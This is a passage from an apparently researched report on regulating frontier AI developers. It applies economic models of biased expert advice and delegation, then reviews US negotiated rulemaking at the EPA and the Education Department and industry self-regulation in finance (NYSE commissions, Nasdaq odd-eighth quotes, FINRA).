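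A warning is also more precise than a reassurance. "Above 0.7" narrows s to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "below 0.7". An agency should therefore take particular notice when a company that usually wants lax rules asks for a strict one. The pattern reverses for a company that wants rules stricter than the public needs, perhaps to keep out competitors. When a large AI developer calls for tough regulation, the agency has to work out which kind of company it is.

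Nobody has measured how far frontier AI developers' preferences differ from the public's, and the gap probably varies by subject. A developer would suffer badly if its model helped someone make a biological weapon, so its views on how to test for that danger may be close to the public's. The gap is likely to be wider over how long to hold back a profitable model.

### Letting the company decide

An agency could also let the company set the rule. The company would always choose s − b, so the rule would be too lax by b and the squared error would be b², or 0.01, less than a third of the error with advice. When the company can credibly send two messages, the error with advice is b² + 1/48, so delegation lowers the error by 1/48, or about 0.021. Delegation also produces a smaller error than deciding with no information, as long as b is below about 0.29, the standard deviation of the agency's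 uncertainty about s.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) proves that a decision maker does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to keep control and rely on the agent's advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. In that case, distrust makes a company's advice so vague that the agency loses more from the vagueness than it would from the company's bias if it handed over the decision.

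However, the agency has to actually give up control of the decision. If it planned to add 0.1 to whatever the company chose, the company would choose a lower figure and the two would be back to cheap talk. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This challenges the usual design of self-regulatory organizations, in which a supervisor can veto the rules.

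A minimum standard, where the agency fixes a floor in advance and lets the company choose anything above it, works better than a veto here. The best floor equals b and lowers the error from 0.010 to 0.009. The gain is small when b is small but grows with b, as the table shows. The last row gives the result for an agency that decides by its own test, which has a typical error of 0.05.

| Who decides, and how | Error if b = 0.1 | Error if b = 0.2 | Error if b = 0.3 |
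|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, with no advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agency, with the company's advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Company, freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Company, above the best floor | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Agency, with its own test | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

In these figures, errors in either direction count as equally harmful. A company that decides for itself always errs on the lax side, which for frontier AI might mean releasing a model that can help kill many people. An agency can avoid every lax error by setting strictness at 1, but the average harm from needless strictness is then 1/3. If lax errors are more than about 33 times as harmful as strict ones, even this crude policy is better than letting the company decide.

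Dessein's result also weakens when the model becomes more realistic. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that taking advice can be better than delegating when the decision maker is unsure how biased the expert is. Regulators are usually in this position with AI companies, whose leaders often say they put safety first. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, found that when the expert has only part of the relevant information, neither delegation nor advice is better in general, however close the two sides' interests are. AI developers have only partial knowledge of their own models, and often discover new abilities after release.

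Delegation can also change what an expert investigates. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models an expert who chooses what to learn. If the expert can also make the decision, it will learn only what it needs to get its own way. An expert who must persuade someone else may have reason to study what both of them need to know, because the listener will discount self-serving research. When this happens, Deimen and Szalay found, advice is better than delegation. A company that could choose its own rules might study only how tests delay its products, while one that had to convince an agency would have more reason to study the dangers too.

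The interests of a regulator and a firm may also conflict only in some situations. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, a manager and a better-informed worker want the same project in three situations and opposite ones in a fourth. With the payoffs in the paper, the manager should let the worker choose freely if the chance of agreement is above 70%. Between about 52% and 70%, the manager should rule out the project that the worker would misuse. Below that, the manager should leave the worker no choice. When people played this game in a laboratory, advisers distorted the facts mainly when interests conflicted, and so revealed more than the standard theory predicts. An AI agency could similarly let companies choose between testing methods but forbid them to release a model that fails testing.

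Agencies may also delegate without meaning to. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. An agency that cannot judge an industry committee's drafts keeps only formal authority, and has in effect let the companies decide without first setting a minimum standard.

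### Agencies with their own tests

An agency that can measure s itself can avoid both vague advice and a biased decision. If its test has a typical (root-mean-square) error of e, following the test gives an average squared error of e², whatever the company wants. The agency therefore does better than a company deciding freely whenever e is less than the company's bias, b. With a test error of 0.05 and a bias of 0.1, the agency's average squared error is 0.0025, a quarter of the company's. At the same bias, the agency needs a test error below about 0.093 to do better than a company restricted to choices above the best floor.

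The agency can therefore know much less than the company and still make better decisions. In *Accept or Reject*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) similarly concluded that for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, taking advice is better than delegating when the decision maker has some private information. Whether to let a company release a model is also a yes-or-no decision.

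A mediocre test can do harm by making the company more willing to lie. Without a test, the company avoids large lies because the agency might act on them and set a rule that even the company would dislike. A test reduces that risk because the agency will partly correct the lie. Moreno de Barreda showed that a precise enough test ends communication altogether, however small the company's bias.

She works through a case with a bias of 0.05, where an expert facing an agency with no test can credibly send three different messages. If the agency has a test with normally distributed errors, the number drops to two once their standard deviation is below about 0.19, and to none below about 0.09. Even a rough test, with a standard deviation of 0.3, makes the three messages less useful. The messages alone would then leave a squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.016 when the agency has no test.

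The agency's test result usually makes up for this, but not always. In another of her examples, the truth is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the expert wants every decision shifted by a third. Without a test, the expert credibly separates one extreme value from the other two, and the average squared error is 1/24, or about 0.042. When the agency gets a test that gives the right value 70% of the time, the expert stops saying anything useful, and the error rises to 6/85, or about 0.071.

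The agency would be better off promising not to run the test, but once the expert has given advice, the agency always gains by checking it, so nobody would believe the promise. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes some settings in which better outside information makes advisers reveal less, but others in which it makes them reveal more. The risk is still a reason to fund government testing properly, because an agency with a small testing budget could lose some of the companies' candor without learning enough from its tests to make up for it.

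### Opposed advisers and advocates

A regulator might consult a second adviser to check the first. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting both is always worthwhile if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

A second adviser who wants the same outcome as the first has little motive to expose the first's exaggerations. If one company exaggerates the safety of a lax rule, another company that also wants a lax rule gains from the exaggeration. A safety group that wanted a stricter rule would object, and the company would know this before it spoke. Even with opposed advisers, a single round of advice does not reveal everything, but Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may reveal the whole truth.

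Thirteen company heads on a board may therefore give advice that is little more reliable than one company head's. However, the model assumes that each expert knows everything relevant, while each AI company knows most about its own AI systems, so several companies can supply more facts than one. An agency could also learn from disagreements between companies, since a developer that lets anyone download its models has different interests from one that keeps them private. On questions such as legal liability, where nearly all developers want the same thing, the agency would need to hear from someone else.

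That other adviser also needs a reason to do the work. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts and legislatures so often rely on partisans instead of one neutral investigator. Nobody can easily observe how hard an investigator searches, so in their model pay depends on the final decision. If one investigator must look for evidence both for and against a change, the investigator is rewarded only when the evidence leads to a decision one way or the other. After finding strong evidence on one side, the investigator has little reason to look on the other, since the two findings could cancel out and leave no reward. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, will both keep looking.

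On an AI committee, a company's scientist might collect evidence that a test is needlessly costly, while a safety researcher from a public interest group looks for dangers the test would miss. Giving such a group a formal role is called tripartism. It works only if the group can pay for research, because a volunteer who has only read the company's slides may oppose the company but has little evidence to bring.

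### Evidence, reputation and collusion

All the models of cheap talk assume that the agency cannot check what it hears, but companies can often supply evidence, such as test logs or access to a model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an older approach in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The results of that approach are much more favorable to the agency. If s is 0.3, a company will show its test results, because otherwise the agency would set the rule at 0.5. Once companies with such mild results disclose them, the agency can treat silence as a bad sign and respond with a stricter rule. Companies with the next-mildest results then have a reason to disclose, and so on until only those with the worst results stay silent.

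This chain breaks if the agency cannot tell whether a company ran the test, since a silent company may have no result to report. An agency can restore it by requiring certain tests and asking for every result. Kartik's own model covers cases between the two approaches, where a company can lie but suffers some harm for doing so. Penalties for false statements increase that harm and, as Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note, can make advice more informative and more attractive relative to delegation.

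Companies also deal with the same agency repeatedly. Suppose that the truth about s comes out after every decision, and that a company caught lying can never again send more than the two vague messages. If b is 0.1, a lie gains the company 0.01 today but loses it about 0.031 in each later decision. The company then does better by staying honest if it gives each decision at least a quarter of the weight of the one before. If today's decision matters ten times as much as usual, the required fraction rises to about three quarters. A reputation for honesty is therefore least reliable when a company is about to release an exceptionally valuable model.

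The agency also has to learn the truth soon enough for it to matter. It may wait years to find out whether a rule was too lax, and an absence of disasters does not prove that the rule was strict enough. The agency also learns little about a company's honesty in years when the company has nothing to gain by lying. The agency's own tests can help. Moreno de Barreda cites earlier work by Olszewski in which the expert wants to seem honest and the decision maker keeps the expert honest by cross-checking.

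The models also assume that the decision maker wants what is best for the public, but elected politicians also want to win. *Expert Captured Democracies*, by Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy, studies a biased expert who speaks publicly before an election. If the expert endorses parties, they compete for the endorsement by serving the expert's interests, and voters lose. Voters gain if the expert argues for policies instead, because the expert's information improves those policies, although a mixture of the two is often better than either alone. The risk of capture is greater for a body that answers to the White House than for an independent agency, since AI companies can offer politicians political support as well as technical advice.

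An agency benefits from hearing opposing advisers only while they remain opposed. If a company quietly funds the safety group that is supposed to challenge it, the two may share the same bias without the agency realizing it. The agency can guard against this by asking every adviser to disclose its funding.

An open deal between the two sides can be less harmful. Suppose a company wants s − 0.1, a safety group wants s + 0.1, and both know s. If they have equal bargaining power and agree on a joint recommendation, they will settle on s, and the agency can adopt it. If the company's wishes carry three times as much weight, they will settle on s − 0.05, a squared error of only 0.0025. Mookherjee (2006) surveyed the wider theory in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* and likewise found that collusion among agents typically widens the range of cases in which delegation works as well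 as any feasible alternative. But if the safety group has no staff and nothing to bargain with, the joint recommendation will be close to what the company wanted.

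## What happened when agencies negotiated rules with industry?

Since 1983, US agencies have formally negotiated rules with the companies they regulate, long enough for researchers to compare the results with those of ordinary rulemaking. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) counted only 35 completed negotiated rules by the end of 1996, fewer than one in a thousand final federal rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote 12 of them, more than any other agency, so most of the evidence concerns pollution.

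### How the procedure works

Congress passed the Negotiated Rulemaking Act in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996. The amended text, in EPA's *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996* (1996), lets an agency head use negotiated rulemaking when it is in the public interest. The agency must consider whether the rule will significantly affect a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee can represent them, and whether the committee's members are likely to agree within a fixed time.

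An agency may start by hiring an impartial "convener" to find the affected parties and ask what concerns them. It then publishes a notice listing the affected interests, the people it proposes as their representatives and a schedule. Anyone who expects to be significantly affected and feels unrepresented has at least 30 days to apply for a seat on the committee. The agency decides who gets a seat, and courts cannot review its decision to set up the committee. A committee normally has no more than 25 members, including at least one from the agency. Members pay their own expenses, although the agency may pay for a member who cannot afford to take part and whose interest would otherwise lack adequate representation.

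A neutral facilitator chairs the meetings, which are generally open to the public. Unless the members agree on a looser definition, consensus means that every interest on the committee agrees, so a single dissent blocks it. If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a proposed rule.

Before setting up the committee, the agency must consider whether it will base its proposal on any consensus the committee reaches, "to the maximum extent possible consistent with the legal obligations of the agency". Such a commitment covers only the proposal, which the agency must still publish for comment, as in ordinary rulemaking, and may change before the rule is final. A court reviewing the final rule gives it no extra deference for having been negotiated.

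An agency's promise to accept any consensus the negotiators reached would raise the problem of capture directly. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that service student loans complained that an Education Department official had made such a promise and that the department had then negotiated in bad faith. Judge Richard Posner ruled against them and wrote that the promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated".

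### The wood stove rule

By the mid-1980s, smoke from home wood stoves was a serious problem in many American towns, and Oregon and Colorado had begun to set their own limits. Stove makers risked facing different rules in every state. In February 1986, the EPA announced that it would negotiate a national standard with manufacturers, state regulators, and environmental and consumer groups.

The committee reached agreement after six sessions. From 1990, new stoves with a catalytic device to burn off smoke could emit an average of up to 4.1 grams of particles an hour, and other stoves up to 7.5 grams. The limit was tighter for catalytic stoves because the devices wear out. EPA published the final rule in February 1988, 749 days after announcing the talks. The agency estimated that buyers would save more on firewood and chimney cleaning than they would pay for the cleaner design. Coglianese found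 no lawsuit against the rule.

William Funk, a law professor, argued in 1987 that the bargain had departed from the Clean Air Act. EPA had relied on a section about new "stationary sources" of pollution, which it normally applied to factories and power plants, and Funk doubted that the section authorized this kind of scheme for a consumer product. The section also requires EPA to base its limits on the best technology shown to work, taking cost into account. Funk thought the committee had instead looked for limits that all its members could accept.

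His wider objection was that negotiation changes an agency's job. An agency is supposed to work out what its statute requires for the public, but in a negotiation it becomes one party among several and treats the statute as a limit on what the parties can agree to. He returned to this argument in a 1997 article in the Duke Law Journal's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Administrative Law Issue*, and in its title he called the result "the Subversion of the Public Interest".

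The rule's defenders can point out that the Act defines a stationary source broadly and that EPA had to justify the limits in public before adopting them. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) sets out the general case for negotiated rules. Outsiders can still comment and sue, and agencies have always bargained informally with the parties they regulate, so the procedure merely makes that bargaining public at an earlier stage.

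The right to sue offers less protection here than it seems to, because a lawsuit needs someone with both money and a grievance, and most of the organizations that could have afforded to sue had just agreed to the rule. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the rule was lawful, since an unlawful rule that suited all the negotiators would probably have gone unchallenged too.

The rule probably helped both the public and the larger manufacturers. The head of the Alliance for Green Heat, a group that promotes cleaner wood heating, wrote in Biodiesel Magazine's *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists* that most of the industry admits the rule saved it from a patchwork of state laws. The Alliance also credits the rule with reducing wood smoke, but says hundreds of stove makers closed in the late 1980s because they could not afford the cleaner technology. This resembles one of Stigler's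 barriers to entry, although any strict limit would have hurt firms that could not meet it.

EPA did not replace the 1988 limits until it issued *Standards of Performance for New Residential Wood Heaters, New Residential Hydronic Heaters* (2015). By then, EPA acknowledged, the technology had improved significantly. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review such standards at least every eight years, and the campaign group Earthjustice had sued over the delay. EPA often misses deadlines for ordinary rules too, so the negotiation may not have caused the delay, but few people have a reason to reopen a settlement that satisfies every organized party.

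### Was negotiation faster?

Supporters of the procedure promised quicker rules and fewer lawsuits. A Clinton administration review reported that negotiation had saved EPA up to 18 months per rule and cut the share of its rules that ended up in court from 80% to 20%.

Coglianese checked both claims. He measured the time from the notice announcing a negotiation to the final rule, and found that EPA's 12 negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average. An earlier study of about 150 of the agency's more substantial rules had found an average of 1,108 days, but it measured from when a rule entered EPA's internal tracking system. For four negotiated rules that researchers had timed both ways, measuring from entry into the tracking system added more than four months, which is longer than the 95-day difference between the two averages.

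Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 article helped launch the procedure, replied that these figures were badly wrong. According to Freeman and Langbein, he argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for some rules and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With these corrections, Harter calculated that negotiation made EPA's rulemaking about 32% faster.

With only 12 rules, a few such choices can decide the result. EPA's pesticide standard for farmworkers took 2,528 days, after one party had walked out of the talks. Without it, the other 11 rules averaged 876 days. Another rule, on leaks from chemical equipment, took 1,823 days, partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the meantime and EPA folded the agreement into a larger rule. Leaving out both rules brings the average down to 781 days, about 30% below the average for ordinary rules. But ordinary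 rules can also be delayed by something like a walkout or by a change in the law, and their average still includes those cases. Negotiation may have saved some time when it went well, but an agency can't know in advance that it will.

The claim about lawsuits was even weaker. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by a former head of EPA and found no study behind it. Court records suggested that opponents had challenged about 26% of the agency's rules between 1987 and 1991. The rate was 35% for significant rules under two major statutes, which are a fairer comparison. Opponents had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%.

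This does not prove that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate of legal challenge for negotiated rules were also 35%, six or more challenges among 12 rules would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. If the rate had fallen to 20%, the chance would be about 2%. Harter answered that none of the challenged rules matched what the negotiators had agreed, and he blamed the lawsuits on EPA's later changes or on matters outside the talks. Coglianese disputed this because some of the lawsuits came from outsiders who objected to terms the negotiators had accepted.

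### Did participants like it?

Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed about 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules, and then about 50 participants in six ordinary rules matched for subject, statute and complexity. Each person answered questions about one rule and scored it from −5 to +5. Kerwin and Langbein published the comparison in 2000, and Freeman and Langbein used it that year to argue that agencies should negotiate more often. EPA gave research support for Freeman and Langbein's article.

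Participants in negotiated rules were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule. They gave the process an average overall score of 2.1, and 78% said the benefits of taking part had outweighed the costs. The difference in satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for each participant's affiliation and how much the rule benefited their organization.

In the negotiated group, 62% of participants also reported learning about technical matters, the issues or the other parties' positions, compared with 17% in the ordinary group. Other participants were the most common source, named nearly four times as often as EPA. But when participants said they had lacked information they needed, the most common explanation was that someone had it and did not share it.

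The sample was probably biased in favor of negotiation. Coglianese noted that seven of the eight negotiations had ended in agreement and that only six of the 101 people interviewed had taken part in the one that failed. Kerwin and Langbein had also dropped the contentious farmworker negotiation because they had trouble locating the people involved. Participants in negotiated rules more often described disputes about compliance and implementation, while those in ordinary rules more often described disputes about the standard itself. People may find it easier to compromise over how to measure pollution than over how much to allow.

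Freeman and Langbein call the extra satisfaction a "legitimacy benefit", meaning that people who help develop a rule find it more acceptable. This can make the rule easier to enforce. But participants would also report high satisfaction with a rule that divided the gains among them at the public's expense.

### Did the rules favor those at the table?

The best available evidence comes from participants' own views of who had influence. About 48% of participants in negotiated rulemakings thought one party had disproportionate influence, close to the 44% in ordinary rulemakings. Both groups most often named EPA itself and big business. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation might allow partial capture, but no more than the ordinary procedure does.

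Negotiation neither created nor removed the gap in influence between environmental groups and business. Among participants in negotiated rules, 41% of environmental representatives said they had little or no effect on the proposal, compared with 8% of general business representatives, and the gap was similar in ordinary rulemaking. Big businesses reported spending an average of $432,000 on research and information, and environmental groups reported spending far less, although the difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample. No environmental representative reported having all the necessary information.

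Neither Coglianese nor Kerwin and Langbein measured whether negotiated rules were better for the public. That would require comparing each agreed text with the statute's goals, or with the draft the agency would have written alone, and then estimating who gained from the changes. Coglianese's data cover time and lawsuits, while Kerwin and Langbein's cover opinions. The claim that negotiated rules favor their negotiators therefore rests mainly on case studies such as Funk's, and the opposing claim rests on interviews with the negotiators.

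A few disputes show how a bargain can shift burdens onto absent parties. In talks about fumes from wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that furniture makers would switch to other dangerous chemicals. The committee agreed to list chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry was not then using. The list put little burden on the furniture makers, but three chemical trade associations without seats on the committee sued over it. Nobody on the committee had much reason to check whether the list was fair to the chemical companies, though it may have been good policy and the companies had their own interests to protect.

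Similarly, tank truck companies were not represented in the talks on cleaner gasoline. They sued because the final rule could make them liable when fuel they carried for refiners failed to meet the standards, and EPA agreed in a settlement to revise the rule. These groups could afford lawyers, unlike the unorganized voters in Stigler's account.

### The Education Department's committees

The Education Department has had much more practice because Congress has required it since 1992 to negotiate most of its rules on federal student aid. The department chooses negotiators from public nominations, typically to represent students, different kinds of colleges, lenders, consumer groups and others. The committee reaches consensus only if no member dissents, and the department is itself a member. The department normally proposes the text the committee agrees on, but it can write its own if anyone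 dissents.

An industry that dissents can block an agreement, but it can't stop the agency from writing a rule on its own. In early 2022, an Education Department committee that included for-profit colleges reached consensus on only two of seven subjects. One subject it failed to agree on was career programs whose graduates earn too little or owe too much. The department then wrote its own rule, finalized in 2023, under which such programs could lose federal aid.

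The Education Department had the same leverage over more recent committees, under a different administration. In summer 2025 one committee met for three days on loan forgiveness for public servants and ended without consensus. In October the department issued a final rule that let it exclude employers it judged to have a "substantial illegal purpose". In January 2026 another committee reached consensus on how to hold college programs accountable for their graduates' earnings. Negotiators in such talks must compare the proposed text with whatever the department would write alone, so a vote for consensus may show only that they expected the department's version to be worse.

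Who sits on a committee also determines whose objections can block a deal. In November 2025 a committee agreed on a definition of professional degrees for new federal loan limits. Under it, students in 11 fields, including medicine and law, could borrow up to $50,000 a year, and other graduate students up to $20,500. The list left out nursing, and nursing organizations protested after the talks ended. The department had allotted seats mainly by type of college, borrower and lender, not by profession, so a member could accept the definition without answering to nurses.

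### Negotiating with a handful of AI companies

Frontier AI meets one of the Act's conditions unusually well, because there are few enough leading developers for all of them to be represented in one negotiation. The strong results on learning suggest that negotiations could teach officials a lot, especially about testing methods. But the public also has an interest in preventing a catastrophe, and no single organization has an obvious right to represent the public.

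The 0-to-1 scale of strictness from the cheap-talk example can illustrate the effect of leaving out that interest. Suppose an agency would set a testing rule at 0.5 if the talks failed, the companies want 0.4 and a safety group wants 0.6. The companies will reject anything above 0.5 and the safety group anything below it, so they can agree only on 0.5. They may still improve the details, for example by finding a cheaper test that is just as reliable. Without the safety group, the companies would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and only the agency's resolve would prevent a laxer rule. The agency may give way if it is eager to announce a deal or unsure what the right level is.

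An AI agency could reduce this risk by deciding how much danger to tolerate and negotiating only over how companies should measure it. It should publish its own draft before the talks begin, so that outsiders can see what the companies changed. It should also pay for the public's representatives to bring their own experts. Finally, it needs to find out which firms outside the talks would bear the costs, because a few large developers might readily agree to duties that fall mostly on smaller rivals or on companies that release their models for anyone to download.

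Speed is a poor reason to negotiate. Even by the most favorable count above, EPA's negotiated rules took more than two years, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. Because models may change that quickly and the companies may have no reason to reopen a rule that suits them, the agreed text should expire on a fixed date unless the agency renews it. If the 1990 Act had governed the 2026 US talks on testing frontier models, the government would have had to publish a list of the affected interests and let anyone left out apply for a seat.

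## Have self-regulatory organizations in finance favored their members?

In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency still writes the final rule. A self-regulatory organization writes and enforces its own rules and depends on its members for money, so it has more room to favor them. Two such organizations in US finance clearly did so. The New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' prices until 1975, and into the 1990s the body that regulated the Nasdaq market ignored a practice that overcharged investors. The evidence about FINRA, which took over from both as the regulator of brokerage firms, is more mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed FINRA as the model for frontier AI in July 2026.

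### How the system works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but let stock exchanges keep governing themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hope never to need it. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites his remark to show that the SEC's role was small at first. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with customers and one another instead of on an exchange. The dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

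Before 1975, the SEC could do little about an exchange that neglected its duties except write rules for it or end its registration. These powers were too drastic to be of much use, and the SEC rarely acted, as it acknowledged in its 1996 report on the NASD and Nasdaq. Congress amended the law in 1975, and since then the SEC has had to approve or review many more of self-regulatory organizations' rules and disciplinary decisions. It can also change their rules itself and censure an organization without closing it.

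Brokerage firms that deal with the public must now join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). A majority of FINRA's directors must be independent of the industry.

FINRA files each new rule with the SEC. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which Thomas says often takes a few months.

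It can take much longer. In *Regulatory Notice 19-17* (2019), FINRA proposed extra duties for "restricted firms", those with a long record of misconduct, and asked for comments by July 1. The SEC published the formal proposal in December 2020, and FINRA announced the final rule in September 2021. FINRA needed a second rule to show investors which firms had the label, and filed it in June 2022. The SEC approved that rule eight months later in its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2023), more than three and a half years after the first comment deadline.

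FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. Many cases end in a settlement, where the firm accepts a penalty without admitting the findings. A firm that contests the charges gets a hearing and can then appeal to a council within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions May 2026* (2026) describes a Houston case that had reached federal court. FINRA had fined the firm $38,000 for inaccurate books and barred a woman named Jones from the industry, partly for giving its investigators misleading information.

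### Fixed commissions

In 1792, 24 New York brokers agreed to charge the public at least a quarter of one percent on every trade. The exchange that grew out of their agreement kept minimum commissions until 1975. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 did not forbid these minimums, and it gave the SEC power over "reasonable" commission rates, which implied that exchanges would go on setting them.

Until late 1968 the commission schedule gave no discount for large orders. A pension fund that bought 10,000 shares paid 100 times the commission of a person who bought 100 shares at the same price, although the larger order took far less than 100 times the work. Brokers could not compete for large customers by charging less, so they offered free research and other services.

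The exchange argued that price competition would ruin weaker firms and give the rest less reason to remain members, so that trading would scatter across many markets. The Justice Department challenged this argument in 1968. The SEC allowed negotiated commissions on the largest orders in 1971 and ended fixed commissions altogether on May 1, 1975. Congress also banned them in the securities law amendments it passed that spring.

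Commissions for large institutions fell by roughly half over the next five years. Small investors gained less at first, and some who placed the smallest orders paid more, until discount brokers such as Charles Schwab grew. The exchange's fears proved exaggerated, since its trading volume more than doubled between 1975 and 1980.

The drop in institutions' commissions is strong evidence that the fixed rates had been well above competitive levels. Fixed prices are also one of the four favors that Stigler thought industries seek from the state. But self-regulation was only part of the cause, because the SEC knew about the fixed rates for four decades and allowed them. Direct regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board also kept airline fares high.

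### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq quoted most share prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer, or market maker, posted a "bid" price at which it would buy and a higher "ask" price at which it would sell. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, called the spread, was a cost to investors. A customer who bought a share at $20¾ and immediately sold it at $20½ would lose 25 cents.

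*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them, including Apple, almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as ⅛ or ⅜. Without odd eighths, the spread on these stocks could not fall below 25 cents. The amount of trading and other common explanations for wide spreads could not account for the pattern, which raised the suspicion that dealers were tacitly cooperating.

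The SEC opened an investigation that fall and obtained thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. It found that dealers had an unwritten convention of quoting a stock only in even eighths of a dollar when their own bid and ask prices were at least 75 cents apart. Quotes for more than 80% of domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier fit the convention. Traders who broke it got angry telephone calls. One trader testified that such calls had worked on him when he was young because "I wanted to be accepted". Some dealers also refused to trade with those who broke the convention.

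Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that ordinary economic differences between stocks, rather than collusion among dealers, explained the pattern, given that brokers often sent orders to preferred dealers regardless of the prices those dealers quoted. The Justice Department found no sign that all the dealers had met and made an express agreement.

However, the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. It is hard to explain why a natural preference for even eighths would disappear there. About 85% of the dealers' quotes on Instinet were better than the best price on Nasdaq. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) examined stocks that moved from Nasdaq to another exchange. Spreads fell immediately for stocks whose dealers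 had avoided odd eighths, but not for the others. Barclay was a consultant to investors who were suing the dealers, but the Instinet figures came from the SEC and support the same conclusion.

The NASD had known about the convention for years. It owned and regulated Nasdaq, and market makers dominated many of its committees. One member of its trading committee called the convention an "ethic" at a June 1990 meeting. The committee decided that the convention was an internal matter for a traders' association. Two years later, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo for its leaders describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers, but the NASD did not investigate.

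After Christie and Schultz's findings became public, the NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit them. Its contract with one outside economist had allowed it to block publication by paying $1,000. In an internal memo, the NASD justified this term by citing the bad publicity that "poor results" might cause.

The NASD was much stricter with firms that its market makers disliked. Some small firms traded actively through an automatic system for small orders, often at the market makers' expense. The NASD made policing these firms a priority and subjected some to special inspections. A New York committee, mostly people from market-making firms, also delayed membership applications from firms likely to use the system and pushed for restrictions on those firms. These delays and restrictions resembled the barriers to entry that Stigler described.

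The NASD was less strict with market makers that refused to trade at their own quoted prices. From 1991 to 1994, it brought only six formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest firms. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The law required the NASD to protect investors and promote an open market, spreads were wider than they needed to be, and the industry's committee members helped keep them wide. Most of the harm came from inaction, so any capture was of the corrosive kind. The SEC's power to approve rules did not help because no official rule required dealers to quote in even eighths, so the NASD had nothing to submit for approval.

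In the 1996 settlement, the NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It had already moved Nasdaq and its regulatory work into separate subsidiaries and given people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. It now agreed to:

- take away industry committees' power to veto disciplinary cases that its staff wanted to bring;
- have professional hearing officers preside over those cases, although industry members would still be a majority on each panel;
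- protect its staff from members' commercial interests;
- build a record that could trace every order from receipt to completion.

The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff.

The SEC also changed the market directly. Rules that took effect in 1997 required dealers to display customers' orders that beat their own quotes, and to publish any better prices they were quoting on private systems. Barclay, Christie, Schultz and two colleagues reported in 1999 that spreads had fallen by about 30%. Because the NASD's reforms came at about the same time, it is hard to say how much the changes in governance contributed. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, which suggests that some peer pressure survived the reforms.

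### Choosing arbitrators

Almost every US brokerage contract requires disputes to go to arbitration instead of court, and FINRA runs the arbitration forum. In a case with one arbitrator, a computer picks ten arbitrators at random. The customer and the firm may each strike four and rank the rest, and the remaining arbitrator with the best combined ranking hears the case.

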